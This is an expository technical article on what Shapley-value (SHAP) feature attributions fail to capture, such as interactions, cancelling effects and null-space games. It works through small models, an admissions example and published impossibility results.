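# What Shapley-value feature attributions leave out, and how to measure it

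## How Shapley values score the features of a model

Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players. Machine learning analysts use the rule to explain a model's output, treating the input features as the players and the output as the proceeds. The result, called a feature attribution, gives each feature a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. Suppose a bank's model predicts an applicant's probability of default from income, debt and age. The attribution splits the difference between this applicant's probability and the average probability into one part for each feature.

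Three methods had already applied Shapley's formula to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the practice its usual name, SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". SHAP is now among the most common ways to explain a model. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (2026), a review of models that predict infections after surgery, reports that SHAP was used for 27 of the 47 black-box models whose developers named an explanation method. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that 39 of 56 papers that used explanation methods to form scientific hypotheses used SHAP, though "SHAP" was one of the search terms, which probably raises the share.

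Each of the n features in a model's input can be known or unknown, which gives 2^n combinations. The model has an expected output for each combination, and SHAP condenses these 2^n values into n scores, one per feature. What can a user learn about the 2^n values from the n scores, and how can they tell when the scores leave out something important?

### From a prediction to a game

In this branch of game theory, a game is a function v that assigns a number, called a worth, to every subset of the players, called a coalition. The coalitions include the empty set, ∅, and the set of all players, N. To turn a prediction into a game, the analyst treats the features as players and defines v(S) as the model's expected output when only the values of the features in coalition S are known. When none are known, v(∅) is the model's average output, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. When all are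 known, there is nothing left to average over, so v(N) is the prediction itself.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, use a model small enough to work through by hand:

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + 2·x2·x3

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 3. The three inputs are independent and each averages zero, so the product of x2 and x3 also averages zero, and the average output is 0. Learning only that x1 = 1 raises the expected output to 1. Learning only that x2 = 1 leaves it at 0, because the product term becomes 2·x3 and x3 still averages zero. The same is true of learning only x3. Learning both x2 and x3 raises the expected output to 2. The table gives all eight values and the interaction terms used later.

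| Known features | Expected output | v(S) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | average of x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 + average of 2·x2·x3 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | average of x1 + 2·x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | average of x1 + 2·x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 + average of 2·x3 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 1 + average of 2·x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 2 + average of x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 + 2 | 3 | 0 |

### Two ways to fill in unknown features

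To compute an expected output the analyst has to fill in the unknown features somehow, and there are two common ways of doing it. In the interventional game the analyst draws them from their overall distribution, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E stands for the average, x_S for the known values and X_rest for the random values of the other features. In the conditional game the analyst draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones:

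v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The conditional and interventional games can give very different scores. Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, the two features are equal throughout the data and average zero, and the input is (1, 1). In the conditional game, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so x2 alone is worth as much as x1 alone, and each feature scores ½. In the interventional game, x2 alone is worth 0, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The interventional scores reflect which features the model uses, but computing them requires running the model on inputs where x1 and x2 differ, and the data contains none.

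Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation. To make the computation manageable, they suggest assuming that the features are independent, which replaces the conditional game with the interventional one. KernelSHAP, their estimation method for any type of model, therefore uses the interventional game. Kumar and colleagues note that the two games coincide when the unknown features are independent of the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says that they agree *only* when all features are mutually independent. This is slightly too strong, because if two features are correlated only with each other and the model ignores both, their correlation doesn't affect either game. Mutual independence guarantees agreement for any model. The features in the example are independent, so the table above applies to both games.

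Practitioners often leave the choice of the value function v to their software. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, consider it the most significant decision in the procedure, because no way of dividing the total can correct for a badly chosen v.

### The formula and its axioms

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in worth when i joins S. In the example, x1 contributes 1 to every coalition it joins. Feature x2 contributes 2 if x3 is already in the coalition and 0 if it is not.

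The Shapley value of a feature is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features can join. Three features can join in six orders. In three of them x2 comes after x3 and contributes 2, and in the other three it comes before x3 and contributes 0, so its average is 1. x3 scores 1 by the same reasoning, and x1 scores 1 because it contributes 1 in every order.

Going through the orders one by one soon becomes hopeless, since ten features can join in more than 3.6 million orders. The usual formula groups together all the orders in which i finds the same coalition already in place:

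φ_i(v) = Σ_S  |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) explains the weight by counting the orders in which features can arrive. The features before i can arrive in |S|! orders and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, out of n! orders in all. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For x2 the formula gives 1/3·0 + 1/6·0 + 1/6·2 + 1/3·2 = 1, as before. With ten features, each score has 512 terms, and every further feature doubles that number.

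Shapley came to the formula from conditions that a fair division should meet, and proved that exactly one rule meets them all. Textbooks now usually state four conditions, or axioms. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* has Shapley's own three, in which a single axiom covers both efficiency and null players.)

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). For a model, this is the prediction minus the average prediction.
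- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features score the same if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

In the example, the axioms determine the scores without any averaging. Linearity lets the analyst score x1 and 2·x2·x3 separately. In the game for x1, the other two features are null players, so x1 receives the full score of 1. In the game for the product, x1 is the null player, while x2 and x3 are symmetric and split the total of 2 equally, so each scores 1.

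Lundberg and Lee restate the axioms as properties of an explanation and conclude that, among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values have all of them. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the axioms govern how a total is divided once someone has chosen v, and that apart from efficiency they do little to justify the scores as explanations. Many other divisions are efficient. For example, giving the product's 2 entirely to x2 would produce the scores (1, 2, 0), which also add up to 3. Symmetry sensibly forbids this because x2 and x3 play identical parts in the model. But splitting a joint effect equally is still a convention, and x2 does not produce half of the product by itself.

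### The game as a cube

A game with three features can be drawn as a cube. Each corner represents a coalition and is labeled with its worth. No features are known at (0, 0, 0), only x1 is known at (1, 0, 0), x2 and x3 are known at (0, 1, 1), and all three are known at (1, 1, 1). Moving along an edge from 0 to 1 adds one feature, and the change in worth is that feature's marginal contribution.

The cube has twelve edges, four in the direction of each feature. In the example, each x1 edge carries 1, while the four x2 edges carry 0, 0, 2 and 2, as do the four x3 edges. An order of joining is a path along three edges from the corner where no features are known to the corner where all are. The contributions along any such path add up to 3, the difference between the values at those two corners, which is why averages over all the paths satisfy efficiency. With n features, the cube has n dimensions,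 2^n corners and n·2^(n−1) edges. Each feature's score is a weighted average over its own 2^(n−1) edges, so it does not show whether those edges carried equal numbers or very different ones.

### Additive games and interaction terms

In one class of games the averaging loses nothing. A game is additive if every coalition is worth the sum of its members' separate worths:

v(S) = Σ v({i}), summed over the members i of S

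Game theorists call additive games inessential, because the players gain nothing by working together. The definition takes v(∅) to be zero, so for a model the analyst first subtracts the average output from every value. In an additive game, feature i makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so its Shapley value is v({i}). Adding the scores of the features in a coalition then gives its value, so the n scores are enough to recover all 2^n values. Linear models give additive games under the interventional reading. Lundberg and Lee show that a feature with weight w then scores w times the difference between its value and its average. The example is not additive, because x2 and x3 are each worth 0 alone but 2 together.

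Interaction terms describe what happens in the other games. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) defines the interaction term of a coalition as the part of v that its members create jointly and that no smaller group among them creates. Game theorists know these terms as Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, and others call them Möbius coefficients. The analyst computes them from the bottom up. The term for a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅). For a larger coalition, the analyst takes its worth and subtracts the terms of all the smaller coalitions inside it, including the empty one, whose term is v(∅). In the example the term for {x2, x3} is 2 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 2. For all three features it is 3 minus the 1 of {x1} and the 2 of {x2, x3}, which leaves 0. Written out in full, the rule is

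m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · v(R), summed over all coalitions R inside T

and adding up the terms of all coalitions inside S gives back v(S). The terms therefore hold exactly the same information as the table of values. A game with v(∅) = 0 is additive when every term for two or more features is zero.

Only two terms in the example differ from zero, 1 for {x1} and 2 for {x2, x3}, and they correspond to the two parts of the formula. This match depends on the averages of the inputs. If x3 averaged ½ instead of zero, the expected value of the product given only x2 = 1 would be 1. The 2 would then split into a term of 1 for {x2} and a term of 1 for {x2, x3}, even though the model had not changed. Interaction terms, like the scores, depend on the input and the data distribution as well as the model.

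The Shapley value has a simple form in these terms. When i joins S, it completes every coalition made up of i and some members of S, and its marginal contribution is the sum of their interaction terms; *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) sets out the algebra. In any one order of joining, then, the term of a coalition T goes entirely to whichever member of T arrives last. Over all orders each member arrives last equally often, once in every |T| orders. Each member's average share is therefore m(T) divided by |T|:

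φ_i(v) = Σ m(T) / |T|, summed over all coalitions T that contain i

For x1 this gives 1/1 = 1, and for x2 and x3 it gives 2/2 = 1. Three features that share a term each get a third of it, and ten features each get a tenth. Other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, divide the terms differently. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, which gives each member of a three-feature term a quarter of it. The remaining quarter is assigned to no feature, so the scores no longer add up to the prediction.

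Once the joint effect is divided, each feature's score combines its own effect and its share of the joint effect in one number. The score of 1 for x1 is an effect that x1 has regardless of which other features are present, while the score of 1 for x2 is half of an effect that requires x3. A user who read the scores (1, 1, 1) as describing an additive game would expect x2 alone to be worth 1, but its value in the table is 0. That expectation would be correct for the model x1 + x2 + x3, which receives the same scores.

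## A sum and a product that receive the same scores

The model x1 + x2 + x3 and the example built on a product make a useful pair:

f1(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2 + x3

f2(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + 2·x2·x3

Both models have an average output of 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), both output 3 and every feature scores 1. Kumar and colleagues chose the pair because the models respond differently to changes in their inputs. Raising x2 from 1 to 2 increases f1 from 3 to 4 but f2 from 3 to 5, while raising x1 by the same amount adds 1 in either model. A practitioner relying on the scores would expect x1 and x2 to matter equally in f2, but the increase in x2 changes the output twice as much.

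In the game for f1, each coalition is worth the number of its members. Subtracting those worths from the table for f2 isolates what the scores miss. The difference is −1 for every coalition that contains exactly one of x2 and x3, and 0 for every other coalition. In this difference game, x2 contributes −1 if it joins before x3 and +1 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so x2 scores 0, and so does x3 by symmetry. x1 is a null player, so it also scores 0.

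By linearity, adding any multiple t of the difference game to the game for f1 leaves the scores at (1, 1, 1). These models have exactly the resulting games:

x1 + (1 − t)·(x2 + x3) + 2t·x2·x3

| t | Model | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | Change in output when x2 rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 1, 1, 1 | +2 |
| 0 | x1 + x2 + x3 | 1, 1, 1 | +1 |
| −1 | x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 2·x2·x3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
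| −2 | x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 − 4·x2·x3 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

The last column equals 1 + t, so we can choose t to produce any effect, including zero or a negative one. All the models have the same prediction, average and three scores.

### The games that score zero

The inverse problem in game theory is to find all the other games with the same Shapley values as a given game. Kleinberg and Weiss solved it in 1985, in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*, long before Shapley values were used to explain machine learning models. Because the Shapley value is linear, two games have the same scores exactly when every player scores zero in their difference. The games in which every player scores zero form the null space of the Shapley value, so describing the null space solves the inverse problem for all games.

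How large is it? A game with v(∅) = 0 has 2^n − 1 worths that can vary freely, one for each nonempty coalition, so the space of games has 2^n − 1 dimensions. The Shapley value is a linear map from that space to lists of n scores. Every list of n scores is possible, since an additive game can give each player any worth, and this means that the map has rank n. A linear map loses as many dimensions as its input has beyond its rank, which leaves the null space with

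(2^n − 1) − n = 2^n − n − 1

dimensions. With three features, that is 4 of 7. With ten features it is 1,013 of 1,023, and with twenty it is 1,048,555 of 1,048,575. Faigle and Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and Linear Transforms of Cooperation Systems*, count one dimension more, because they let the empty coalition have a worth of its own.

These counts measure how many ways games can differ without changing the scores, not how much the scores leave out about a particular model. A linear model with twenty features, for example, has an interventional game with no part in the null space. But other models can have games with a part there. If the inputs are independent and average zero, an analyst can build a model for any game by multiplying the inputs in each coalition, weighting each product by the coalition's interaction term, and adding the results. That model has the chosen game at the input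 where every feature equals 1.

*Games with Identical Shapley Values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues, 2018) surveys bases for the null space built from simple games. A basis is a set of games such that every game in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Two of the bases have one game for each group O of two or more players, which the paper calls an oligarchy. There are 2^n − n − 1 such groups, which matches the dimension of the null space.

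In the "dog eat dog" game, which Koji Yokote introduced in 2015, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains exactly one member of O, and 0 otherwise. In the "scapegoat" game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all but one of the members of O, and 0 otherwise. Every player scores zero in both games. Players outside O score zero because they don't change the worth of any coalition. The members of O are interchangeable, so they must have equal scores, and those scores must add up to the worth of the full coalition, which is 0 because it contains all of O.

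For a group of two, "exactly one" and "all but one" mean the same thing, so the two games are identical. The difference between f2 and f1 is this game for the pair {x2, x3}, multiplied by −1. With three features, there are four building blocks, one for each of the three pairs and one for the group of all three. In the dog eat dog version of the three-feature block, each feature is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth 0. Every feature in a model with this game would get a score of zero, even though learning any one of them alone raises the expected output by 1.

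Béal and colleagues prove that numbers other than "one" and "all but one" also work. For each group, an analyst can pick any number from 1 up to one less than the group's size, and give a worth of 1 to the coalitions that contain exactly that many of its members. The resulting games always form a basis of the null space. Adding the n games in which a single player is worth 1 to every coalition it joins gives a basis for all games, in which the weight on each single-player game is that player's Shapley value.

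It follows that every game is the sum of an additive game, in which each player's worth is its Shapley value, and a game in the null space. Kleinberg and Weiss had already observed this. For f2, the additive part is the game of f1, and the null-space part is −1 times the game for the pair {x2, x3}. The scores describe the additive part completely but contain no information about the null-space part, so one cannot tell from the scores (1, 1, 1) which row of the table above produced them.

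### Guessing a model's behavior from its scores

An analyst with the full list of worths could tell f1 from f2. For some pairs of models even the full list is not enough. Suppose that the inputs follow the standard normal distribution, as Kumar and colleagues assume in their version of the example, so that the square of each input averages 1. Consider a third model:

f3(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2 + x3 + 1 − x2²

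The output of f3 at (1, 1, 1) is 3 and its average output is 0. The added part, 1 − x2², equals 0 when x2 = 1 and averages 0 when x2 is unknown, so every coalition has the same worth as in the game for f1. The scores are again (1, 1, 1), but raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 now lowers the output to 2.89. f3 has no interactions. In an additive model like this, a feature's score is the value of its term at the input minus the term's average over the data, so the score doesn't depend on whether the term is rising or falling at that input.

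Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, use additive counterexamples of this kind to prove a general result about attribution methods that are linear and "complete", their word for efficient. These methods include interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained. In their setting, a user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether a small increase in x2 would raise the output, and answers it by applying a rule to the scores. The rule can be arbitrarily complex and can involve randomness.

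Two numbers measure the rule's performance. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it answers "yes" for any model where "yes" is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it answers "no" for any model where "no" is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would also reach 1. No rule based on the scores can do better, because f1 and f3 have the same scores. A rule that answers "yes" with probability p for f1 must do the same for f3, so it is right about f1 with probability p and about f3 with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, and the worst cases over all models can be no better than these two.

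The theorem requires a class of possible models rich enough that a model's behavior near the input doesn't tightly limit its behavior elsewhere, and some of the data must lie elsewhere. The counterexamples depend on this freedom because they offset a change near the input with a change in the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* names neural networks as a class that easily qualifies. Linear models do not qualify, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere, and a feature's score, value and average determine its weight unless the value equals the average.

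The main theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained models. The tasks included detecting spurious features and recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as guessing. They also found that once a user has settled on a concrete question, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can beat more complex attribution methods. For f1, f2 and f3, one further run at (1, 1.1, 1) separates them, with outputs of 3.1, 3.2 and 2.89.

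The theorem rules out a guarantee for inferences about local behavior when the user knows little else about the model. It is not a result about interactions, since its counterexamples contain none. The game for f3 is additive, so measuring how far it departs from additivity would reveal no problem. The theorem also does not cover SHAP with the conditional game, or imply that a given score is wrong as a share of the prediction.

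*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on models that make predictions from groups of features, calls it unsurprising that linear scores fail to approximate a highly nonlinear model, and contrasts this with its own impossibility result for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. This overstates the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues' result requires a rich class of models, but the individual models in a counterexample can be as simple as f3, which has one squared term.

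In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how much a user has to know about a model for the scores to help. The user starts with the model's general class and its prediction for one input, which leave a set of possible models, and then receives the scores for that input. They call the scores uninformative if, for almost any finite sample of other inputs, every pattern of predictions that was possible before the user saw the scores is still possible afterwards.

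By this standard, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the explained input. If the data has a continuous density, other sampled points almost never share a value with that input. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of these sampled points and give it any output, without changing the average or the outputs that affect the scores. The same holds for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. For additive models, SHAP recovers the exact value of each feature's term at the explained input, minus the term's average, but the user still cannot rule out any pattern of predictions at the other sampled points.

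Limiting the trees' depth changes the answer, because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves and a large enough sample can use up all of them. A tree that fits such a sample has no spare leaves for adjusting its scores, so the scores can exclude some patterns of predictions. Günther and colleagues conclude that scores become informative once the model class is simple enough, and suggest supplementing explanations with facts such as how stable the model is. However, they count scores as informative if they sometimes exclude a pattern that the prediction alone allowed. This is a low threshold, and scores that meet it may still not show the user what happens when x2 rises.

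### Credit and the effects of changes

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these tests apply them to a task they were not designed for. Shapley designed his rule to divide a total among players, not to predict what would happen if one of them worked harder. The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning takes this position. It warns that a positive Shapley value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, and that Shapley values can't be used to work out how much a credit score would rise with an extra €300 of yearly income.

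On this view, the equal scores of f1 and f2 are not an error. Both models produced 3 more than their average, and the axioms divide the 3 equally in each case. This answers the charge that the scores make false predictions, since they make none, but it leaves open what a user gains from knowing the division. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values are not a natural solution to the human goals of explanation, and that repairing their mathematical problems adds complexity, such as causal reasoning. A rejected loan applicant, for example, usually wants to know what to change, and an accurate division of credit does not tell them that.

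Molnar's chapter recommends pairing the scores with ceteris paribus plots, which show the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. At (1, 1, 1), the plot for x2 is a line with slope 1 for f1, a line with slope 2 for f2 and a falling curve for f3, so the plots distinguish all three models. But they don't show the effect of changing two features together. In f2, raising either x2 or x3 alone from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the output, while raising both adds 6, because the product term grows from 2 to 8.

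## An admissions rule in which gender scores zero

A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived university admissions rule that uses only an applicant's gender g and department d:

f(g, d) = g + d − 2gd

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else ("women" below), and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The university admits an applicant if f is positive, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. Department 1 therefore admits only men, and department −1 admits only women. Changing any applicant's gender would reverse the decision.

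Suppose the four combinations of gender and department are equally common, so that g and d are independent and average zero. A woman who applies to department 1 has the input (1, 1). Her output is 0, which is also the average output, and the university rejects her. Learning only her gender or only her department raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and learning both brings it back to 0. The four worths, 0, 1, 1 and 0, form the "dog eat dog" game for a pair, one of the building blocks of the null space. Gender and department each contribute +1 when they join first and −1 when they join second, so both score 0.

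The same calculation gives the scores for the other applicants:

| Applicant | Output | Decision | Gender score | Department score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, department 1 | 0 | reject | 0 | 0 |
| Man, department 1 | 2 | admit | 0 | 2 |
| Woman, department −1 | 2 | admit | 2 | 0 |
| Man, department −1 | −4 | reject | −2 | −2 |

Gender scores zero for every applicant to department 1, although nothing else affects the decision within that department. The zero could be defended for the woman in the first row, because her output equals the average and leaves nothing to divide, but the man in the second row has an output 2 above the average. The zeros mislead people who see only part of the table, such as the rejected woman or an auditor of department 1. An auditor with access to both departments would see some nonzero gender scores, since their absolute values average 1 over the four rows.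 Kumar and colleagues conclude that the averaging hides a discriminatory effect, which their Shapley residuals, covered in a later section, would reveal.

### Which effects vanish

To see which effects cancel in general, it helps to break the game into pieces that are either credited or not. Interaction terms don't do this cleanly. In the admissions game they are 1 for gender, 1 for department and −2 for the pair, and each feature's half of the −2 cancels its own 1. Fourier terms separate the pieces better. The Fourier term for a coalition T is

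χ_T(S) = (−1)^|S ∩ T|

The Fourier term χ_T(S) equals 1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number, so it flips sign each time a member of T joins S. Its order is the number of features in T. Every game v can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of Fourier terms, and the weight β_T on χ_T is the average of v(S)·χ_T(S) over all 2^n coalitions S.

In the admissions game, the coefficient for gender is (0 − 1 + 1 − 0)/4 = 0, and the one for department is also 0. The coefficient for the pair is (0 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −½, and the constant term is the average worth, ½. The whole game is therefore

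v(S) = ½ − ½·χ_{g,d}(S)

The axioms give the scores of any Fourier term. Features outside T are null players and score zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share the total χ_T(N) − χ_T(∅) equally. This total is (−1)^|T| − 1, which is −2 if T has an odd number of members and 0 if it has an even number. By linearity, the Shapley value of feature i in any game is

φ_i(v) = −2 · Σ β_T / |T|, summed over the coalitions T of odd size that contain i

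Terms of even order contribute nothing to the scores, however large their coefficients. The admissions game has only a constant and a term of order two, so both of its scores are zero.

This may seem to contradict the earlier example, in which the product 2·x2·x3 gave x2 and x3 a score of 1 each. The game for that product is worth 2 when both features are known and 0 otherwise, which in Fourier terms is

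½ − ½·χ_{2} − ½·χ_{3} + ½·χ_{2,3}

The order-one coefficient of −½ gives x2 a score of −2·(−½) = 1, and the order-two term adds nothing. So an interaction between two features is not the same as a Fourier term of order two, because the product here also has order-one terms. It has them because x2 contributes 0 or 2, which averages 1. In the admissions game, gender contributes +1 or −1, which averages 0, so no order-one term remains.

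The scores miss even-order terms, and they can also miss odd-order terms, which can cancel one another. For example, if a term for three features has coefficient 3 and each of those features has an order-one coefficient of −1, each feature scores −2·(−1 + 3/3) = 0.

### Estimating scores from paired coalitions

The cancellation of even-order terms has a practical use in estimating scores. With many features an analyst can't compute every worth, so KernelSHAP fits an additive game to a sample of coalitions by weighted least squares. Practitioners had found that the estimates improve if they pair each sampled coalition S with its complement, the coalition of all features not in S. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They split the game into an odd part and an even part:

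v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(complement of S)) / 2

v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(complement of S)) / 2

The odd part contains the Fourier terms of odd order, and the even part contains the rest. Every feature has a Shapley value of zero in the even part because S and its complement have the same worth there. Reversing the order in which the features join therefore flips the sign of each feature's contribution, and the contributions cancel when averaged over all orders.

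Now suppose an analyst fits an approximate game to the sampled worths. At S, the error is the sum of an odd part, o, and an even part, e. At the complement, it is e − o. Adding the squares gives

(e + o)² + (e − o)² = 2e² + 2o²

The cross terms cancel, so errors in the even part no longer affect the fit of the odd part, on which the scores depend. In the admissions game, KernelSHAP requires the two scores to add up to 0, the difference between the woman's output and the average. If the sample contains only the coalition {g}, which is worth 1, but not its complement {d}, the fit gives gender a score of 1 and department a score of −1. Adding {d}, also worth 1, pulls the fit equally in the other direction, so both features get the correct score of 0.

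Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved a special case in *Shapley Values*, a 2025 paper on paired sampling. If a game has no interactions among more than two features, paired sampling gives the exact scores, and one joining order and its reverse are enough. Fumagalli and colleagues' result explains this, because the odd part of such a game contains only order-one terms, which an additive game can fit perfectly. They also prove more generally that, with paired samples, a fit with terms up to an odd order k gives the same scores as one with terms up to order k + 1.

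Their estimator, OddSHAP, therefore does not estimate even-order terms. It samples pairs of coalitions, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled worths, and uses the trees to find the largest odd-order terms. It then fits those terms and all the order-one terms by least squares and computes the scores with the formula above.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 features, using about 100 sampled coalitions per feature. OddSHAP had the lowest average squared error on the four games with 60 or more features and the second lowest on the other four. Its average rank was 1.50, against 2.62 for the runner-up, RegressionMSR. Two methods that beat it on smaller games, PolySHAP-3 and FFD-RD, have no results for the four large ones. With 10,000 samples, modeling roughly a thousand interactions cut the error at least sixfold, and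 as much as 62-fold, compared with LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP that models no interactions.

When there are too few samples for the regression, OddSHAP falls back on the tree ensemble's scores, and it overfits if it includes too many interactions. With paired sampling, m coalitions give only m/2 separate observations of the odd part. Unpaired sampling still did worse on every dataset in the comparison, but Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing is not guaranteed to do better.

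None of this helps the rejected woman. Her exact gender score is 0, and a better estimator only gets to 0 faster.

### Classifiers in which relevant features score zero

Features that affect the decision can score zero in other classifiers too. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, searched exhaustively through small Boolean classifiers, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, and found many such cases. They judge the scores against a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it leaves a set that is not sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

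For the woman who applied to department 1, neither gender nor department alone guarantees rejection, but the two together do. The only minimal sufficient set contains both features, so both are relevant even though each has a Shapley value of zero.

The examples below come from the follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). The inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

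| Classifier | Input | Output | Relevant features | Scores, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 if x3 = 0; x2 if x3 = 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | x1, x2, x3 | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
| (x1 and x2) if x3 = 0; x1 if x3 = 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | x1 | −0.417, −0.042, 0.083 |
| 1 if x4 = 1 and exactly two of x1, x2, x3 are 1; otherwise 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | x1, x2, x3 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 |

In the first classifier, x3 selects which of the other two features determines the output. It is relevant because x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together guarantee an output of 1, and neither does so alone. Learning x3 = 1 lowers the expected output from ¾ to ½ when only x1 = 1 is known, and raises it from ¾ to 1 when only x2 = 1 is known. It makes no difference when neither or both of the other features are known, so the contributions of −¼ and +¼ cancel. In the classifier's Fourier expansion, x3 appears only in two second-order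 terms, with coefficients −1/16 and +1/16.

The third classifier has the opposite problem. Its irrelevant feature, x4, has the largest score. With x1, x2 and x3 all equal to 1, the output is 0 whatever x4 is. But when some of those three are unknown, learning x4 = 1 doubles the expected output, since an output of 1 requires x4 = 1. The score of 0.17 averages these increases in the worths of coalitions, and no decreases offset them. The dispute is over whether an explanation should credit a feature for effects that disappear once the other features are known.

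Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. They take any non-constant Boolean function, make a copy that reads a separate set of features, and add a switch feature that chooses between the two. If both copies receive the same values and output 1, the switch is relevant but scores zero. The proof shows that the problem isn't confined to small classifiers, but not that it is common. For n features, where n is odd, the construction guarantees at least 2^(2^((n−1)/2)) − 2 classifiers with a relevant feature that scores zero. With five features, that is 14 out of about 4.3 billion. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that the bound is loose, and the true number could be far higher. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the same kinds of mismatch in practical decision trees and decision diagrams.

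The significance of the examples depends on how one interprets a score of zero. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes a coalition's worth, but it does not imply that every feature with a score of zero is like this. Huang and Marques-Silva follow earlier work on feature attribution in taking a zero to mean no contribution, and their examples refute that interpretation. The examples do not show that the Shapley value violates its axioms, because neither the switch nor x4 is a null player.

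### Changing the game

The same group later narrowed its diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some sets of features should not count as coalitions. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argued that only the choice of game is at fault. On this view, an analyst can keep Shapley's formula but should replace the expected output that defines the game.

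Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) illustrate their objection in *The Explanation Game* with a model that has two binary features. If x1 = 1, the output is always 1. If x1 = 0, the output is 1 − 6α when x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α when x2 = 1, where α is any nonzero number. At the input (1, 1), x1 = 1 alone guarantees the output. Yet x1 contributes α if it is added first and −α if it is added second, so it scores 0, while x2 scores α. The model's designer can make x2's score as large as they like by increasing α, which changes outputs only when x1 = 0.

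In their replacement game, a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. They estimate its Shapley values with a tool called nuSHAP. In the example just given, x1 now scores 1 and x2 scores 0. In the classifier with a switch, x2 scores 2/3, while x1 and the switch x3 score 1/6 each. For the rejected woman, gender and department score ½ each.

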